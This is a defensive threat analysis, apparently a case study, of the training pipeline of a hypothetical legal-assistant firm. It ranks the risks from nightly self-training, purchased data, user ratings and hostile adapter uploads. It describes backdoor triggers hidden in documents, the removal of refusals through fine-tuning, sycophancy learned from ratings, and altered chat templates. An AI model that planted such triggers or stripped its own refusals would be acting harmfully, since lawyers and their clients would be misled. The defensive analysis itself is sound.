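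| Would the gate notice? | Lost refusals, but not a backdoor | Lost refusals, but not a backdoor | Lost refusals, but not flattery | Not if the change is small each night |
| Can Tarnbrook undo it? | In minutes, by removing the adapter | In about ten days, by retraining | In hours, by restoring an earlier version | In hours, if it also cleans the logs |
| Main control | A gate for every adapter | Provenance records and a trial with and without the data | Caps on each account and on the total weight of ratings | Comparison with a fixed reference model |
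| Risk that remains | A backdoor known to someone at the firm | A trigger that turns up in a legal document | Honest users who reward flattery | Slow change in something the gate doesn't test |

In the first row, a writer who supplies 300 records controls only 0.25% of the shared model's original training data, but 300 is several times the number of records that planted a backdoor in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. Capping ratings at 20 per account each month would cut the busiest account's share from 1% to 0.05%, but it would not address a preference that most lawyers share, such as liking to hear that their case is strong.

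The nightly job also affects firms with private adapters, because each adapter loads on top of the shared model. An adapter trained in March would run on April's weights, a combination nobody has tested. Putting all 400 adapters through the gate would take 240,000 answers a night. Tarnbrook could do less testing by keeping the adapters on a fixed version of the shared model and retesting them whenever it replaces that version.

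Removing the purchased dataset takes longest because so much later training builds on it. Tarnbrook would have to retrain from the original open model, leaving out both the supplier's records and the answers the suspect model wrote.

### Ranking the inputs

The nightly job comes first, followed by the purchased dataset, user ratings and customer uploads. It may seem odd to put uploads last, since a hostile customer can remove nearly all of an adapter's refusals. A rough calculation shows why:

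extra harmful answers per day = users × requests per user × share that should be refused × rise in attack success rate

Suppose each lawyer sends 20 requests a day, and the assistant should refuse one request in a thousand. A hostile upload raises the attack success rate at an average firm from 2% to 92%:

30 × 20 × 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.54 extra harmful answers a day.

Now suppose the nightly job raises the shared model's rate by a tenth of a point each night. After fifty nights the rate is five points higher:

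12,000 × 20 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 12 extra harmful answers a day.

The nightly job overtakes the hostile upload on the third night. Over the fifty days, it produces about 306 extra harmful answers, compared with 27 from the upload. The gate would probably pass every version, because a rise of a tenth of a point is less than one extra harmful answer in 600 requests.

The calculation treats all harmful answers as equally bad and assumes that everyone at the hostile firm uses the assistant normally. Someone who has deliberately removed the refusals would presumably ask many more harmful questions. But Tarnbrook's base model is public, so this person could download it and remove its refusals without Tarnbrook. If Tarnbrook had licensed a more capable private model, hostile uploads would give customers something they couldn't get elsewhere and should rank higher.

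The purchased dataset and the ratings are harder to rank. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that honest ratings can spoil a deployed model, whereas no backdoor from purchased records seems to have been publicly confirmed. But Tarnbrook can reverse a bad round of ratings in hours, and the gate could catch flattery if Tarnbrook added a test for it. A backdoor would pass the gate and take ten days to remove. It could also be unusually harmful in a legal assistant, because lawyers upload documents that their opponents wrote. If a phrase in an opponent's contract made the assistant overlook a clause, the lawyer would have little reason to suspect the model.

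### Whether the nightly bias would grow

The steady rise in that calculation is an assumption. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such a bias grows when models train on their own outputs. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness and a superstitious belief in luck, then trained each generation on text written by the previous generation.

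With supervised training, they normally restarted from the original model in each cycle, so only the generated text carried over. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of experiments, which used free-form documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, counting growth as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, in the fourth cycle or later. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one case where the belief in luck grew, planting it with 26 examples instead of 24 made it fade almost to nothing.

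With preference training, by contrast, traits could grow reliably when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights and favoured the newer model's answers over the original's. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

Tarnbrook's job falls between these set-ups. It uses supervised training, which is reassuring, but it continues from last night's weights and trains only on answers that users liked. Growth is therefore plausible but far from certain. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It cites research in which political bias increased over successive cycles, and other work in which models that graded their own training came to favour their own outputs more strongly. Liu, Fu and Ho's self-training experiments, in which refusals declined over 500 steps, are another reason for concern.

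The most useful change would be to restart each night's training from an approved model. A bias would then be less likely to build up in the weights, although it could still persist through the data, as some traits did for at least 20 cycles in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. But each restart would also discard what the model learned on earlier nights, so Tarnbrook would have to keep the good examples and train on them again.

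The gate should also compare each candidate with the approved model, not with last night's version. Tarnbrook still has to decide how large a difference should stop a release. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for models that repeatedly improve themselves, sets its drift limits from calibration data. Tarnbrook could similarly base its limit on how much the results vary by chance when it runs the job several times on the same data.

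*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends releasing updates in stages, with automatic rules for accepting or reversing them. Tarnbrook could first run the new model on copies of real requests without showing anyone the answers, then give it to a few firms. This would slow improvements, so the survey suggests stricter checks for systems that can do more damage. Tarnbrook may not need to update the model every night. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated retraining system that went back to the first version of its model after more data made the model worse, following a rule against adding data once accuracy exceeds 99%.

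A long run of successful updates shouldn't reassure Tarnbrook too much. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that one successful update is not evidence of lasting safety, and that shared models can cause failures at many sites at once. If Tarnbrook's shared model goes wrong, all 400 firms could have the same problem at the same time.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
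|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nightly job | Purchased dataset | Ratings | Uploads |
| Private adapters become part of the shared model | Uploads | Nightly job | Purchased dataset | Ratings |
| Customers may supply a grader for their own adapter | Nightly job | Purchased dataset | Ratings | Uploads |
| Tarnbrook loses its earlier versions | Nightly job | Ratings | Purchased dataset | Uploads |
| The nightly job restarts from an approved model | Purchased dataset | Nightly job | Ratings | Uploads |

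Suppose Tarnbrook notices that some firms have excellent adapters and merges them into the shared model. A hostile upload would then reach 12,000 people instead of 30. It would cause 216 extra harmful answers a day at full strength, or about 22 if merging left only a tenth of the effect. The damage would also be harder to undo, because deleting the adapter file doesn't remove its changes from the shared weights. *Development-time threats*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, warns that merging adapters from different parties increases the threat of data poisoning.

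If Tarnbrook let customers supply a grader, they would have much more control over training, but uploads would still rank fourth. A customer could remove refusals with a file of harmless-looking prompts, so Tarnbrook would need to probe the grader as well as filter the data. More adapters might lose their refusals, some by accident. But each would still serve about 30 people, and it would take 22 firms with such adapters at once to match the 12 extra harmful answers a day from the nightly job. If a customer's grader also chose answers for the nightly job, it would rank first.

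Tarnbrook could lose its earlier model versions by honouring a promise to delete everything derived from a client's documents. Correcting the nightly job would then take ten days of retraining, and the existing model would give about 120 more harmful answers in that time if it stayed in service. Ratings would rank above the purchased dataset because they would lose their quick fix, whereas the purchased dataset already required retraining.

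Restarting the nightly job from an approved model moves it down to second place. The job still changes the model for everyone without a person's approval, but the gate can now check the whole change each time.

### Checking the table against published threat models

*ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit. Its entry on training data poisoning, revised on 31 July 2026, covers most of the table. The older wording, still in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, describes attackers who modify a dataset or its labels. The new version explicitly includes fine-tuning data and the manipulation of feedback and data collection, so it now covers Tarnbrook's ratings.

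Comparing the table with these catalogues reveals several omissions.

**The base model.** Tarnbrook's table starts with the company's own training, but MITRE points out that an attacker may have compromised a downloaded model before anyone fine-tunes it. Li and colleagues describe planted behaviour that stays dormant until ordinary fine-tuning by the victim activates it. Tarnbrook could therefore test the download, find nothing wrong, and then activate the behaviour by fine-tuning the model. The evidence comes only from models with up to 3 billion weights, and the attack was much weaker when the victim's task conflicted with the planted behaviour. Tarnbrook still has reason to test after training, even if the original model passed. The base model probably belongs near the purchased dataset in the ranking. A well-known publisher is less likely to be hostile, but replacing the model would mean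 redoing all of Tarnbrook's training.

**Files other than the weights.** A model file can include a template that determines how the software presents each request to the model. Attackers can alter this template to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, and MITRE added an entry on this in July. Tarnbrook therefore needs to check the hash of the whole package. Retraining would not help if the company kept using the altered template.

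The table leaves out outside labelling services and Tarnbrook's own staff. MITRE notes that an attacker can corrupt a private dataset through such a service. An employee who can edit the script that selects the best-rated answers has more influence over the nightly job than any user, so changes to the script need a second reviewer.

**Confidentiality** is the most serious omission for a legal assistant. The nightly job trains the shared model on answers written for individual firms, so the model could later repeat one firm's secrets to another. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) lists this danger alongside deliberate poisoning. Li and colleagues describe base models that an attacker has altered to make it easier to tell whether a particular text was in the victim's fine-tuning data. Just knowing that a law firm holds a certain document could be damaging.

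OWASP suggests storing user-supplied information in a database that the model can consult, so that the company can change it without retraining the model. For Tarnbrook, this would mean a separate database for each firm. A bad document could still mislead the assistant, but deleting it would end the problem. Tarnbrook could also honour a client's deletion request without destroying its earlier models. The assistant might match a firm's writing style better with an adapter than with a database, so some firms would still want an adapter.

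Neither catalogue fully covers the risk that Tarnbrook ranks first. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, but a nightly job can do harm without one. MITRE's advice on safety training does warn that fine-tuning can remove earlier safety behaviour and that companies need a thorough plan for testing the result. But its controls include neither restoring an earlier model nor capping one contributor's share of the training data. (It does mention rollback for the memories that AI agents store.) OWASP's entry covers biased, toxic and falsified data, but not harmless data that weakens refusals. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the problem more completely, warning that a model that keeps learning could become unsafe through deliberate poisoning or by accidentally unlearning its safety training.

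### Where the experiments agree, and where they don't transfer

The experiments all show that training a model on one subject can weaken its refusals on others without making it much less useful. They also show that an ordinary safety test usually detects the weakened refusals, unless they appear only in response to a trigger.

They agree much less about how much data it takes. Li and colleagues found in their own comparison that weight-editing attacks had less effect on recent open models than on earlier ones. A backdoor that had reportedly spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models did not spread at all in models with 1 to 4 billion weights. A number from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the safe limit for Tarnbrook's model.

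The access behind each result also determines which of Tarnbrook's inputs it applies to:

| Result | What it depended on | Where it applies at Tarnbrook | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt removes refusals (Microsoft) | Control of the grader and all the training | Uploads, if customers can supply a grader | One purchased record or one user's rating |
| Ten examples remove refusals (Qi and colleagues) | Control of all the training data | Uploads | Ten records among 120,000 |
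| A hundred harmless examples weaken refusals (Guo and colleagues) | Training all the weights, with harsh settings | The nightly job, if it changes all the weights | Adapters trained gently |
| A few dozen records plant a backdoor (Souly and colleagues) | A trigger that clean data doesn't contain | The purchased dataset, and perhaps uploads | A general loss of refusals |
| One example restores refusals (*Safety at One Shot*) | Training on the safety example alone | An accidentally damaged model | A suspected backdoor with an unknown trigger |

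The third row suggests that the nightly job's 500 answers could also weaken the model's refusals, even if the lawyers' ratings were fair, because nearly all the answers show it being helpful. Training an adapter each night, with small update steps, would reduce this risk.

### Which controls work in several cases

| Case | Filtering the content | Provenance | Release gate | Limits on training access | Keeping a clean version |
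|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile grader | Little help | Only for changes to the grader | Strong if the host runs it | Strong | Strong while the host keeps the model |
| Hostile upload | Catches openly harmful data | Identifies the customer | Strong, except against triggers | Strong | Strong |
| Customer with downloaded weights | None | None | None | Only before the download | None |
| Harmless company data | Little help | Traces the data afterwards | Strong | Little help | Strong |
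| Poisoned supplier records | Partial | Finds affected models once a source is suspect | Weak against triggers | Partial | Strong if it predates the data |
| Ratings and self-training | Little help | Identifies which model wrote the data | Strong with a fixed reference | Strong against one user, weak against a shared preference | Strong if the logs are clean |

A release gate and a clean earlier version help in the most cases because neither depends on knowing anyone's motive. Tarnbrook needs both, because without the gate it may not notice that it should roll back, and it may have nothing safe to roll back to unless it has kept a clean version.

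Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another, so Tarnbrook can't make up for a missing gate by buying a base model with extra safety training. Provenance does little to prevent most of the damage in the table, but if a supplier turns out to be dishonest, it may be the only way for Tarnbrook to find out which of its earlier versions are clean.
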